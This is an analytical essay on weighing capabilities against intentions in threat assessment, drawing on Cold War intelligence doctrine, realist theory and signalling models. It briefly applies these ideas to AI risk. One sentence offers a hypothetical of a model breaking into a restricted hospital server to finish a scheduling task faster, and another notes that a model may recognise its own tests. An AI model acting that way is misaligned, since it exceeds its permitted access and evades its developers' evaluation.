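# Capabilities versus intentions in threat assessment, and whether the rule applies to AI

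## What do capability, intention and threat mean?

Threat assessment is the work of judging who could do harm, how badly, and how much to prepare against it. For example, a small country might share a river border with a larger state that keeps twelve divisions and a good stock of bridging equipment within a day's march of the water, enough to cross and take the capital. The larger state's leaders have never threatened to do so, trade is good, and the small country's diplomats know of no plan to invade. The oldest difficulty in threat assessment is that the small country can count the divisions but cannot directly observe what the leaders intend, and next year there may be different leaders.

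Under the capabilities rule, the small country should plan against what its neighbour can do, not what it thinks its neighbour intends. Military planners have long given this advice, and so have realist scholars, who hold that states must protect themselves because no higher authority will. Their main reason for the rule is that intentions are hidden and can change.

The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence. An AI system may be able to do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks, even if nobody has seen it try. Is the ability alone enough reason to treat the system as potentially hostile? Should rules for AI take effect when the ability appears, or only after someone has seen the system misbehave? The answers depend a good deal on what "capability", "intention" and "threat" mean, because each word has a loose everyday sense and a narrower one.

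### Capability, gross and net

The clearest definitions come from American intelligence officers of the 1950s. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had borrowed much of its vocabulary from the armed forces, and in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, Abbot E. Smith, a historian working in intelligence, tried to define the most popular of the borrowed words. The paper appeared in January 1956 in an issue of the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, on capabilities, though the public copy carries only the dates of its release in the 1990s and its posting online in 2007.

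Smith defines a capability as a course of action within an actor's power. In intelligence work, the word covers only courses of action that would affect one's own side if the actor carried them out. So the twelve divisions by the river are resources, and the capability is "cross the river and take the capital". When an estimate described the "capabilities" of the Soviet satellite states for attacking Greece and Turkey as too limited for conquest, Smith wrote that the drafter should have said "resources". Another estimate used "capabilities" for the prospects of Iran's communist party gaining control of the country by default, where the right word for Smith was "chances".

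Smith then distinguished gross capability, which is what an actor could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, which is what it could do against the opposition it would actually meet. His example of gross capability is an estimate that the Chinese Communists could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina, which doesn't address whether the United States or anyone else could stop them. His examples of net capability include a judgment that Israel's army of 49,000 could defeat any of its immediate neighbours, and another that the Chinese Communists could take the island of Quemoy if Chinese Nationalist forces were their only opposition.

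An actor's gross capability changes only when its own strength or skill changes, while its net capability also changes when the other side's does. Smith noted that if the United States and the Soviet Union both grew stronger in the same proportion, the gross capabilities of each would rise but their net capabilities would not change. In the river example, the small country can do nothing about its neighbour's gross capability, but it can reduce its neighbour's net capability by mining the crossings.

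Sloppy drafting hides the difference. Smith quoted an estimate that Soviet forces had the capability of "overrunning" continental Europe within a relatively short period. He pointed out that this could mean the Soviet army could defeat everything the West put in its path, or only that it had enough men and transport to spread across the continent if nobody resisted. No national estimate of the time gave the net answer for Europe, because working it out required American war plans, which intelligence agencies did not have.

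Harold D. Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a reply in the same journal, disliked the distinction between gross and net capabilities. The words reminded him of General Motors' gross and net income, as if a capability were a fixed sum with deductions. He argued that a gross capability would be a capability in a vacuum, and that without opposition the Soviets could do almost anything. For Kehm, every capability is net and holds only under stated conditions. The Soviet ability to start a peripheral war in Thailand, for example, depended on whether Burma and Thailand's treaty allies backed the Thais. He has a point, since a list of what an actor could do unopposed has no natural end. But Smith's terms are still usable if anyone who states a capability also says what opposition he has assumed, or that he has assumed none.

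### Intention and motive

An intention is the action that an actor plans, or that others expect it to take. A motive is the reason behind the plan. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo makes this distinction in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence services judge their adversaries. She uses "political intentions" for beliefs about an adversary's foreign policy plans towards the status quo, and considers a state's motives for keeping or changing the status quo a separate matter.

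Suppose the large neighbour does plan to seize the province on the far bank. It may want the province's mines, or it may fear that a third power will use the province as a base against it. The intention and the invasion would be the same in either case, but the remedy depends on the motive. A promise to keep the third power out might satisfy the neighbour if it is acting from fear, but would not if it wants the mines.

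Yarhi-Milo sorts perceived intentions into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo. An opportunistic state would like a larger share of power and may even have contingent plans for getting it, but it does not actively seek the change and will not act while it expects to lose a lot by doing so. Its intentions therefore depend partly on its net capability. If the small country lets its river defences decay, a neighbour with no present plan to invade may form one, even though what the neighbour ultimately wants has not changed.

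### Threat as a product

Defence analysts commonly write that threat equals capability times intention. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, went looking for the source of the saying and traced it to a 1958 article by the American political scientist J. David Singer, "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma". Singer's version reads:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

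The later shorthand leaves out that his formula concerns perceived threat and that both factors are estimates. A state that estimates badly can therefore perceive a great threat where there is little, or miss a serious one.

Capability and intention have no units, so the formula is a way of thinking rather than a calculation, but invented scores from 0 to 1 can show how it works. If the large neighbour has a capability of 0.8 and an intention of 0.05, its threat is 0.04. If a band of raiders has a capability of 0.1 and an intention of 0.9, its threat is 0.09, so the raiders are the bigger worry. But if the analyst has set both intentions too low by 0.1, the raiders' correct score is 0.10 and the neighbour's is 0.12, which makes the neighbour the greater threat. The same mistake about intention changes the threat score more when the actor is more capable.

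If either factor is zero, the product is zero, whatever happens to the other factor. Singer, writing about disarmament, proposed reducing capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. In Greenhough's reading, the Cold War ended through a change in intent instead, when the fall of the Soviet Union reduced hostile intent to zero. A planner of the capabilities school would object to calling the threat zero, since most of the missiles were still there.

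An intention of exactly zero is hard to accept because it means the assessment would not change even if the neighbour tripled its army. To enter that figure honestly, an analyst would have to be certain of the neighbour's plans for as long as the estimate is meant to last. In a late Cold War text from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, the author raised this problem about the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders were then reducing their capability for a ground offensive in Europe, and he asked whether future leaders' intentions would be benign once economic reform had succeeded. He wrote that he "would not bet my country's security on it".

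Smith had already reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He accepted that, in principle, a nation that is politically, morally or psychologically unable to do something lacks that capability. But analysts can usually show that a country is physically unable to do something, and only rarely that it could never bring itself to do it. Few people, he noted, would have predicted that Tito would turn against Stalin, that the Germans would support Hitler or that the United States would give up isolationism. Analysts can therefore be much surer of a zero for capability in Singer's formula than of a zero for intention. Smith advised counting every physically possible course of action as a capability, "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible".

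Smith's best example is Iceland. Britain could certainly conquer it, and American security would suffer if it did. Smith left the conquest out of his estimates because it served no British objective that he knew of, at least in peacetime. In Singer's terms, he gave British intention a very small number. A stricter planner would decline to estimate intention at all, which amounts to giving every country the same number. Threats would then be ranked by strength alone, and Britain would count as a greater danger to Iceland than any weak but openly hostile country. Everyone who uses the capabilities rule refuses to set intention at zero, but they differ a great deal over whether to set it below one.

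Another weakness of the formula is that its two factors are not independent. Capability can shape intention, as it does in Yarhi-Milo's opportunistic state. An analyst's estimate of one can also affect the estimate of the other. An analyst who infers hostile intent from a growing arsenal, and then multiplies that intent by the size of the arsenal, has counted the same weapons twice.

### Three rules under one name

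People who invoke the capabilities rule may be making any of three claims, and a good argument for one can be a poor argument for another.

Under the estimating rule, intelligence officers report what the other side can do. The rule is less strict than its reputation suggests, and both Kehm and Smith thought an estimate of capability could also discuss intention. Kehm complained that people kept forgetting a part of the American army's doctrine, under which the intelligence officer should also say which capabilities the enemy would more probably use, wherever he had evidence for a view. Smith wanted national estimates to cut the possibilities down to "two or three or half a dozen" and to explain why each seemed more or less likely.

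The planning rule is to prepare for what the other side can do. According to Kehm, a commander should test each course open to him against each enemy capability before he chooses. Smith reports that some officers went further and held that a commander must treat every enemy capability as if the enemy were sure to use it. He called this "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever done it. Kehm also strongly objected to an officer, later a general, who taught his men to plan against the enemy's most dangerous capability, because this assumes that the enemy will choose that capability, which is a guess about intentions. On Kehm's analysis, worst-case planning therefore departs from the capabilities rule, though it is often taken for the rule's purest form.

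The triggering rule is to act when the capability appears. The small country might announce that it will call up its reserves, or at the extreme strike first, as soon as its neighbour moves bridging equipment to the bank. Smith and Kehm do not argue for any such rule. Smith gives an example of accepting the other two rules without this one. He wrote that no American estimate would leave out the Soviet capability for war with the United States, which plainly had to prepare for such a war. Yet he judged a purely preventive attack on the Soviet Union "politically and morally unthinkable" for any foreseeable American government.

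The three rules also burden different people in different ways. An estimate takes some work to produce. A plan costs money and displaces other plans. A trigger usually puts a burden on the other party, whether or not that party meant any harm, so it needs a justification that the estimate and the plan do not. For AI, the estimating rule means testing what systems can do, the planning rule means building defences, and the triggering rule means requiring safeguards or a halt once a test reveals a dangerous ability. Someone can favour the tests and the defences and still oppose the automatic halt.

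### The AI terms

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on huge amounts of text and other data, measures how far the output is from a target, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Later rounds reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Engineers choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they discover much of what a model can do only by testing it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

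For AI systems, the term "disposition" largely takes the place of "intention", the term used for states. A disposition (technical papers also say "propensity") is how a system tends to behave in given circumstances, whether or not it has plans. If people ask a model a hundred times for a working tool to break into a network, and it supplies one twice and refuses the other 98 times, the two successes establish the capability. The model's disposition, in those circumstances and with that wording, is to refuse 98 times in 100. The distinction between gross and net capability also applies to AI, since a model that can break into an undefended practice network may not be able to break into a bank whose staff are watching.

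The same capability can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Misuse is harm by a person who deliberately uses the system to cause it, such as a criminal who directs a model to break into a hospital's network. Misalignment is the system's pursuit of ends that its developers and users did not intend. For example, hospital staff might give the model a scheduling task, and it might break into a restricted server to finish faster. An accident is harm that neither the person nor the system aimed at, as when an engineer mistypes an address during a security exercise and the model attacks the live network instead of the practice copy. In misuse, Singer's second factor, intention, belongs to the criminal. In misalignment, its nearest equivalent is the model's disposition. The accident involves no hostile intention, so the formula gives a threat of zero even though the hospital goes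 offline.

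## Why have military planners and realists put capabilities first?

### The commander's list

A field commander has to place his troops before he knows what the enemy will do. Under the American military doctrine of the 1950s, his intelligence officer helped by listing what the enemy was able to do. The officer first studied the weather, the ground, and the enemy's strength, supplies, training and morale. Smith wrote that this information became a statement of capabilities only after the officer had "constructively brooded over it." The list gave gross capabilities, meaning what the enemy could do if unopposed, because deciding how to oppose the enemy was the commander's job.

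Under the stricter teaching, the officer had to list everything of consequence that the enemy could do, and improbability was the worst reason for leaving something out. Soldiers even argued over whether he could add an opinion about which course the enemy would choose, since some thought only the commander should judge this. The method appealed to Smith because schools can teach officers techniques for working out what a nation can do, while predicting what it will do takes "divination" and luck as well as knowledge.

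Smith nevertheless departed from the doctrine in national estimates, which inform a government rather than a commander. A commander has one mission and usually one enemy, but a government has interests everywhere, and any sizeable country could harm them in so many ways that a full list would be too long to be useful. Smith therefore let drafters omit courses of action that would hardly matter. He also let them omit courses that the country was unlikely to take, which was the real breach of the doctrine. He gave three grounds for calling a course unlikely.

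- **It would serve none of the country's objectives, or would work against them.** This is why he ignored a British conquest of Iceland. The Soviet Union could likewise have given up its satellites and retired into isolation, and Britain could have scrapped all its armaments to save money. Smith warned that objectives change and often conflict, and that nobody could be sure which ones would guide West Germany in years to come.
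- **Political, moral or psychological compulsions stand in the way.** Soviet rulers, he suggested, might be psychologically unable to live in genuine peace with capitalist states even if they thought it useful. He trusted this ground least, hence his advice to reject no course as impossible.
- **It would cost the country more than it gained.** Very little leaves the list for this reason alone. Most ruinous actions have already failed one of the other tests, and those that remain are mostly military and too important to omit. Smith kept a Soviet war against the United States on the list, along with a Chinese Nationalist invasion of the mainland and a South Korean attack on the North, though he thought such actions improbable.

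So an improbable action stayed in the estimate if it could do enough harm. This rule is much milder than the strictest version of the doctrine, which Smith thought commanders had hardly ever followed.

Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) draws a similar distinction between commanders and governments. Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, first wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She thought the rule sound for commanders, and blamed the near disaster in Korea in November 1950 on generals who had presumed that China did not intend to intervene. But governments also ask their intelligence services what is going to happen, and officials who have just been surprised find little comfort in learning that someone had recognised the capability.

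Grabo also attacked the usual reason for the rule, that analysts can measure capabilities but can only guess at intentions. Working out how a secretive state had organised its forces often took years. Analysts usually underestimated forces during a build-up, and they often estimated supplies by assuming that supplies move with the troops. In Vietnam and Laos, the communists' intentions were sometimes clearer than their capabilities, because captured documents and prisoners revealed plans for a whole season while nobody could say how much ammunition was reaching a given unit.

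Grabo asked readers to imagine the German high command in the spring of 1944, looking across the Channel at the Allied forces massed in Britain. It would have been absurd for the Germans to say they could see the capability but not judge the intent. States do not usually pay for a huge build-up unless they expect to use it, so Grabo thought an extraordinary build-up was often the best single evidence of intention. But her argument depends on a change. The small country in the river example learns much more if its neighbour suddenly brings up bridging equipment and calls out its reserves than it does from twelve divisions that have sat in the same barracks for twenty years.

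### The most likely action and the most dangerous

By 1994 the American army required intelligence officers to forecast the enemy's actions, which stricter officers in Smith's day had forbidden. One manual from that year required them to tell the commander what the enemy was doing, could do and would most likely do. Another required them to rank the enemy's courses of action by probability. Colonel Frank Smith (2016), in *The Importance of Why*, traces the practice to the Second World War, when American analysts began to deduce intentions from capabilities. During the Cold War, Soviet forces followed their doctrine closely enough for analysts to forecast from it.

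Some officers wanted to return to the old rule of putting capabilities first. Davis, an army major, argued in *Predictive Intelligence* that nobody could meet the army's own conditions for a reliable forecast. A forecaster would have to identify every feature of the battlefield that might affect the operation and know what the enemy commander preferred to do in similar situations. He would have to think like a foreign general with thirty years' service. A commander who trusted the forecast might put his main effort in the wrong place, and he would be reacting to what he supposed the enemy would do when he should be making the enemy react to him.

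Davis went too far in concluding that the "most likely" course is no more probable than any other, because an uncertain forecast can still be better than chance. A commander also cannot be strong everywhere, so he has to rank the dangers. Davis would have him rank them by terrain, mission and the capabilities of both sides, but this means ignoring any evidence about the enemy's plans.

*Intelligence Theory*, a chapter of United States Marine Corps doctrine, says an intelligence officer should identify both the most likely enemy course of action and the most dangerous. The chapter agrees with Davis that intentions are harder to estimate, because they exist only in the enemy's mind and he may hide them, change them or not yet have made them up. But it adds a difficulty about capabilities that Davis does not address, which is that the enemy acts on his own view of what he can do. In 1968, American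 analysts did not think the Vietnamese communists were capable of a nationwide offensive, but the communists believed they were and launched one.

### Crowe's two theories of Germany

Diplomats had faced the same problem long before, in a form that scouting or questioning prisoners could not solve. In *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (Crowe, 1907), the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe advised the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, on what Germany wanted. He found two theories that fitted the facts. Either Germany was deliberately working towards mastery of Europe and the seas, or it had no such plan and was promoting its trade, culture and influence wherever it saw a peaceful opening.

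Crowe could not confidently choose between the two theories. German statesmen denied having a grand design, but governments rarely announce designs on their neighbours. The growing German navy didn't settle the question either, because under both theories Germany would be wise to build the strongest fleet it could afford. Crowe also saw a flaw in the theory of a grand design. If Germany was secretly preparing to overthrow British power, it should have been doing everything it could to keep Britain friendly, and it plainly wasn't.

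Crowe then argued that there was "no actual necessity" for Britain to decide whether German expansion was planned. Unplanned expansion might become planned at any stage. And if Germany came to dominate Europe without meaning to, it would be as formidable a menace as if it had planned to. This second reason is more radical because it would hold even if Britain knew exactly what Germany intended. It assumes that a state with that much power will be dangerous whatever it wanted while gaining it.

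Crowe's recommendations were more restrained than this might suggest. He planned against Germany's capability but tied confrontation to its conduct. Britain should start building two ships for every German one, without trying to dictate the size of the German fleet, which was Germany's own business. It should not obstruct peaceful German expansion, but should turn to "determined opposition" at the first sign of harm to British or allied interests.

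Crowe also considered evidence of intentions. He spent much of the memorandum reviewing twenty years of German behaviour, including quarrels over southern Africa, Samoa and China, to show that British concessions had won no goodwill. He applied a different standard to his own country. Britain's command of the sea would naturally inspire fear everywhere, he wrote, and Britain could escape a hostile coalition only by keeping its policy in line with the interests of most other nations. That works only if other nations can tell what Britain's policy is and trust it to continue, and Crowe thought Britain could not safely trust Germany in the same way.

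### The realist argument

Later realists turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory with four premises. No authority stands above states, so a state under attack cannot count on rescue. Other states' intentions are hidden. Those intentions can change faster than anyone can raise an army. And a state that misjudges them may not survive to correct its mistake. Realists conclude that a state should base its plans on what others can do to it and make itself strong.

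John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, is among the best-known defenders of this view. In *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer (2006) calls the lack of a higher authority the "911 problem", after the American emergency number, because a state in trouble has nobody to call. Unlike Kenneth Waltz, whose theory starts only from the lack of a higher authority and the wish to survive, he thinks that fear between states also requires uncertainty about intentions. If all states wanted merely to survive, and all of them knew it, they would have nothing to fear. His argument therefore depends on whether states can know each other's intentions. Mearsheimer accepts this, and says that a critic who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

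#### Are intentions really hidden?

Sebastian Rosato's *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) makes the fullest case that states cannot reliably read one another's intentions. He argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. In a later chapter, *Against Optimism*, he also disputes the claims that states sometimes get firsthand information, that declarations and interests can be informative, and that several weak clues can add up to a strong one. His book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* examines the cases that should be hardest for his argument, in which great powers supposedly trusted each other. These include Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, and the Soviet Union and the United States at the end of the Cold War. In every case, he argues, the governments remained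 acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and so competed for security.

Uncertainty and competition both vary in degree, though. Crowe was writing just after the British-American period ended, and he wanted Britain to outbuild the German fleet two to one. Governments that cannot be sure of any country's intentions may still have good reason to worry about one country more than another.

Charles Glaser goes further and argues in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that states can infer one another's motives. He later replied to Rosato directly, with Kydd and colleagues, in *Correspondence* (2015). A state that wants only to be safe can often make do with forces that are good for defence and poor for attack, while a state bent on conquest cannot. So when a state gives up offensive forces, it may be sending a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would lose too much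 by imitating. On this view, an analyst who studies what a state builds learns about its motives as well as its strength.

Mearsheimer likes the idea in theory, but objects that in practice it is hard to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. His interviewer cited Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who cut the forces most useful for a surprise attack until the West found it very difficult to go on suspecting him. Mearsheimer replied that the West relaxed because the Soviet empire, and then the Soviet Union, collapsed. But any trust Western governments felt before the collapse must have had another cause, and Gorbachev's cuts are the obvious candidate. Cuts reduce the ability to attack as well as signalling a lack of desire to, so even this case does not clearly show whether the West was responding to Soviet capabilities or intentions.

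#### Do they change too fast?

Even if Glaser is right that a government can learn what its neighbour intends today, it may learn little about what the neighbour will intend later. Rosato distinguishes a state's present plans from the plans it will have after reconsidering, and Mearsheimer calls future intentions "simply unknowable". A new leader can reverse a policy in an afternoon, whereas the small country by the river would need years to train an army. This is the realists' best premise, because better spying does not remove the uncertainty about future plans.

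Intentions are still not equally likely to change in every direction. Grabo pointed out that most countries usually continue what they were already doing, and that analysts who assume this without saying so are usually right. The small country's diplomats could assume the same of their neighbour and be right for thirty years, but the realist worries about the thirty-first. The argument therefore also needs its last premise, that a single mistake can be fatal.

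#### How much should a fatal mistake count?

Stephen Brooks, in "Dueling Realisms" (1997), showed that realists disagree about putting capabilities first. Waltz's followers assume that states plan on the possibility of conflict, so if a neighbour could attack, they prepare for it. A second group, which Brooks called postclassical realists, assumes that states plan on the probability of conflict and weigh military safety against other goals, above all a strong economy. Postclassical realists can accept that no authority stands above states and that intentions are never certain, but they deny that a state should treat a remote danger in the same way as a likely one. Geography, technology and economic interests all affect how likely an attack is, and a state that ignores them will spend money on remote dangers when it may later need that money for serious ones.

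In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok makes a related objection from economics, arguing that the theory implicitly treats national survival as an absolute goal when people actually trade it off against other goals. Caution can also provoke the other side. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on Rosato's article, accepts that states that arm out of uncertainty set off arms races and crises. This is the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures make the other less safe and prompt it to respond.

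On policy, Mearsheimer reasons much as Brooks's second group would. His interviewer asked whether permanent uncertainty about the future justified attacking Iraq before it could acquire nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer said that he had weighed the advantages and disadvantages and preferred containment, even if it meant living with Iraqi nuclear weapons. He was confident that Saddam Hussein would not use them against the United States, because American retaliation would have made it suicide. This forecast of an adversary's behavior rests on the third of Abbot Smith's grounds, that the country would lose more than it gained by acting. A realist can apparently make such forecasts when the incentives are stark enough.

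#### Do states respond to strength alone?

If states judged threats by capabilities alone, weaker states would ally against the strongest. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), argued that they ally against the most threatening state instead, and that threat depends on total power, proximity, offensive strength and how aggressive the state's intentions appear. His best evidence is the Cold War, when most of the other rich industrial countries allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, even though the United States was the stronger superpower.

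A defender of the capabilities rule can accept much of this. Three of Walt's four factors are physical, and any serious estimate of net capability already includes distance and offensive strength. An army across an ocean can do less to France than an army in Germany can. The rule leaves out Walt's fourth factor, aggressive intentions, which is hard to do without when two neighbours are about equally strong and equally close but only one makes people nervous.

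The theory also starts from the premise that no state can know what others want, yet it makes a stronger claim about intentions than that premise seems to allow. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer writes that every great power ultimately aims to maximise its share of world power and dominate the system. He derives this from the situation that states are in, without claiming to know what any leader is thinking.

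### How leaders and intelligence services judge intentions in practice

Governments do judge intentions, whether or not they should, and Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence they use. Her three cases were American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

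Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations. On the "behaviour" thesis, observers look at costly actions other than arms policy, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation. On the "capabilities" thesis, they look at the adversary's forces, especially large changes in them. Her own "selective attention" thesis is that what people notice depends on who they are and where they work. It fitted the cases better than the other two.

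She argues that political leaders rely on their existing expectations and theories, and on vivid impressions such as those from meeting the other side's leader in person. They are reluctant to use drier material such as weapons inventories, even when it is extremely reliable. Leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to dismiss its reassuring acts as a trick or as something its economy forced on it. Mearsheimer gives the economic explanation for Gorbachev's behaviour. He may be right, but his account shows how hard it would be for any Soviet concession to change a sceptic's mind.

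Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the observers were right about Soviet or German intentions, so her study can't settle the dispute between Rosato and Glaser. It does suggest a less flattering reason why intelligence services put capabilities first. They give priority to collecting data on the adversary's weapons and become experts in them over the years. They then predict the adversary's intentions from its weapons, partly because weapons are the evidence they know best.

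## When is it rational to plan on capability alone?

The small country by the river has to decide whether to mine the crossings. It knows that its neighbour could invade but thinks that it probably won't. Whether the country can leave the neighbour's intentions out of the decision depends on how much the mines cost, how much good they would do, and how much it could expect to learn about those intentions if it tried. A simple calculation can combine these factors, using numbers that are illustrative and not estimates of a real danger.

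### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the neighbour is hostile, meaning that it will attack if it can. Let L be the loss from an attack, r the share of that loss that the mines would prevent, and C the cost of the mines in the same units as L. On average the mines save p × r × L, so they are worth laying when

p × r × L > C

Suppose L is 1,000, r is 0.5 and C is 5. The mines would save 500 in an attack, so they pay for themselves if p is above 5/500, or 1%.

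To use this test, the country only needs to be confident that p is above 1%. Its analysts may disagree over whether p is 3% or 30%, but the mines are worth laying either way. This is the best argument for the capabilities rule. But the country does need that confidence. If the chance of a British attack on Iceland is one in 100,000, mines against the Royal Navy are a waste of money, however capable the Royal Navy is. So even a planner who claims to ignore intentions relies on a rough judgment about them.

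The calculation also assumes that the capability is known, but states hide their strength as well as their plans. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' estimate, because they had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

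### What evidence about intentions can change

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the small country initially sees a 5% chance that its neighbour is hostile, then asks to inspect the neighbour's depots. A friendly neighbour would pass 99% of the time and otherwise fail because of some mix-up. A hostile neighbour would pass less often because it has something to hide.

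Among 10,000 neighbours of this kind, 500 would be hostile and 9,500 friendly. About 9,405 of the friendly ones would pass. If hostile neighbours pass 90% of the time, 450 of the 9,855 passes come from them, so a pass lowers p only from 5% to about 4.6%. If hostile neighbours pass half the time, a pass lowers p to about 2.6%. For a pass to bring p below 1%, fewer than 95 of the 500 hostile neighbours (19%) can pass.

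An inspection that catches half of all hostile neighbours is useless for deciding whether to lay the mines, because the country should lay them whatever the result. But the same inspection can change the decision about a more expensive precaution. If a larger garrison would also prevent half the loss but costs 20, its threshold is 4%, so the country should build it if the probability of hostility is 5% but not if it is 2.6%. Intentions can therefore be ignored if and only if the precaution is cheap and the available tests are poor at telling hostile intentions from peaceful ones.

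A test that is too weak to reassure anyone can still give a useful warning when a neighbour fails it. With the weaker test, 50 hostile neighbours and 95 friendly ones fail, so a failed inspection raises p from 5% to about 34%. Suppose that calling up the reserves would prevent half the loss at a cost of 100, so that it is worth doing only if p is above 20%. The country should not call them up on its neighbour's capability alone, but it should do so after a failed inspection. A sensible government might well take cheap precautions on capability alone and expensive ones only when it has evidence of hostile intention.

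If the country repeated the inspection and each result were independent of the others, three passes on the better test would bring p below 1%, while the weaker test would take eighteen. But a neighbour that has learned to hide its bridging equipment from one inspector can probably hide it from the next, in which case later passes would add very little. AI developers have the same difficulty when they test a model's disposition, since a model that recognises one test may recognise the others.

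### Words and costly signals

These calculations depend mainly on how often a hostile actor would pass the test. If the test is a promise of peace, every hostile actor can pass it, because making a promise requires no sacrifice. If hostile and friendly neighbours promise peace equally often, hearing the promise leaves p at exactly 5%.

Fearon argues that threats may not reveal whether a state is willing to fight. In his example, one state is deciding how much territory to take, and the other can first announce what it would fight for. If a fierce announcement would make the first state take less, the second would make one however little it was willing to fight. The first state knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little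 effect on German leaders, one of whom had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia meant it, but would have had reason to give the same warning even if it had been bluffing.

A state can sometimes learn another's intentions from a statement that the other gives up nothing to make. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes how Russia asked Germany in 1876 what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and very politely, that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that a threat may turn the other side into an enemy, so a state that cares little about the issue would rather not make one. This reasoning applies less to promises of peace, because a hostile state that makes one wants to be believed and loses nothing if it is.

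An act usually has to be a costly signal to reveal intentions. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a commitment that the public at home will punish him for breaking. Both seem to work on politicians. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, in which each kind of signal affected how the members judged a leader's resolve.

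Even a signal that requires sacrifice reveals a state's intentions only if a state without those intentions would lose more by sending it. Andrew Kydd (2000) found that a state can reassure others that it is peaceful if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a version of Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two states interact, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. They simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or compete, see what the other did, and then choose once more.

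| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It competes while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other competes | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose the same amount when the other side cheats, but only the hostile type would rather cheat than cooperate. The outcome of the first round depends on its stakes, a factor α that multiplies the payoffs in the table for that round. The second-round payoffs are not scaled.

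Suppose the first-round stakes are α times the later ones, and each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. Each also expects benign states to cooperate at first and hostile ones to compete. A hostile state that competes at once has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2α. If it cooperates first and competes later, it has a one-in-three chance of gaining α + 2 and a two-in-three chance of losing α. Competing at once is therefore better when α is above 2/3. A benign state expects 2/3 from cooperating, whatever α is, and α/3 from competing, so it cooperates as long as α is below 2. Cooperation therefore shows that a state is benign when α is between 2/3 and 2. Below that range, a hostile state does better by imitating a benign one, and above it, a benign state does better by competing.

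Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's claim that states that want only security can always find a suitable set of signals, however much they distrust each other. This is true in this model, but the range of suitable stakes can be very narrow. If the chance that the other side is benign falls to one in twenty, the first-round stakes must be between 10% and about 11% of the later ones. Realists object that real governments will rarely find a gesture of the right size, and this objection is reasonable when distrust is this high.

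To test the model's predictions, Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so a cooperative first move was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often at intermediate stakes, as the model also predicted. But when the chance of a benign partner was only one in three, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at those stakes. Students playing for a dollar differ greatly from foreign ministers, but Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation.

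Yoder and Haynes also argue that a rational state cannot ignore such signals, and therefore cannot assume the worst about others. The premise is right, but the conclusion needs care, because a state can take full account of a signal and still act as it would have without it. For example, the small country should still lay the mines after lowering p from 5% to 2.6%.

### Gorbachev's offer

In practice nobody knows how often a hostile state would send a given signal. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to disband six tank divisions and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary.

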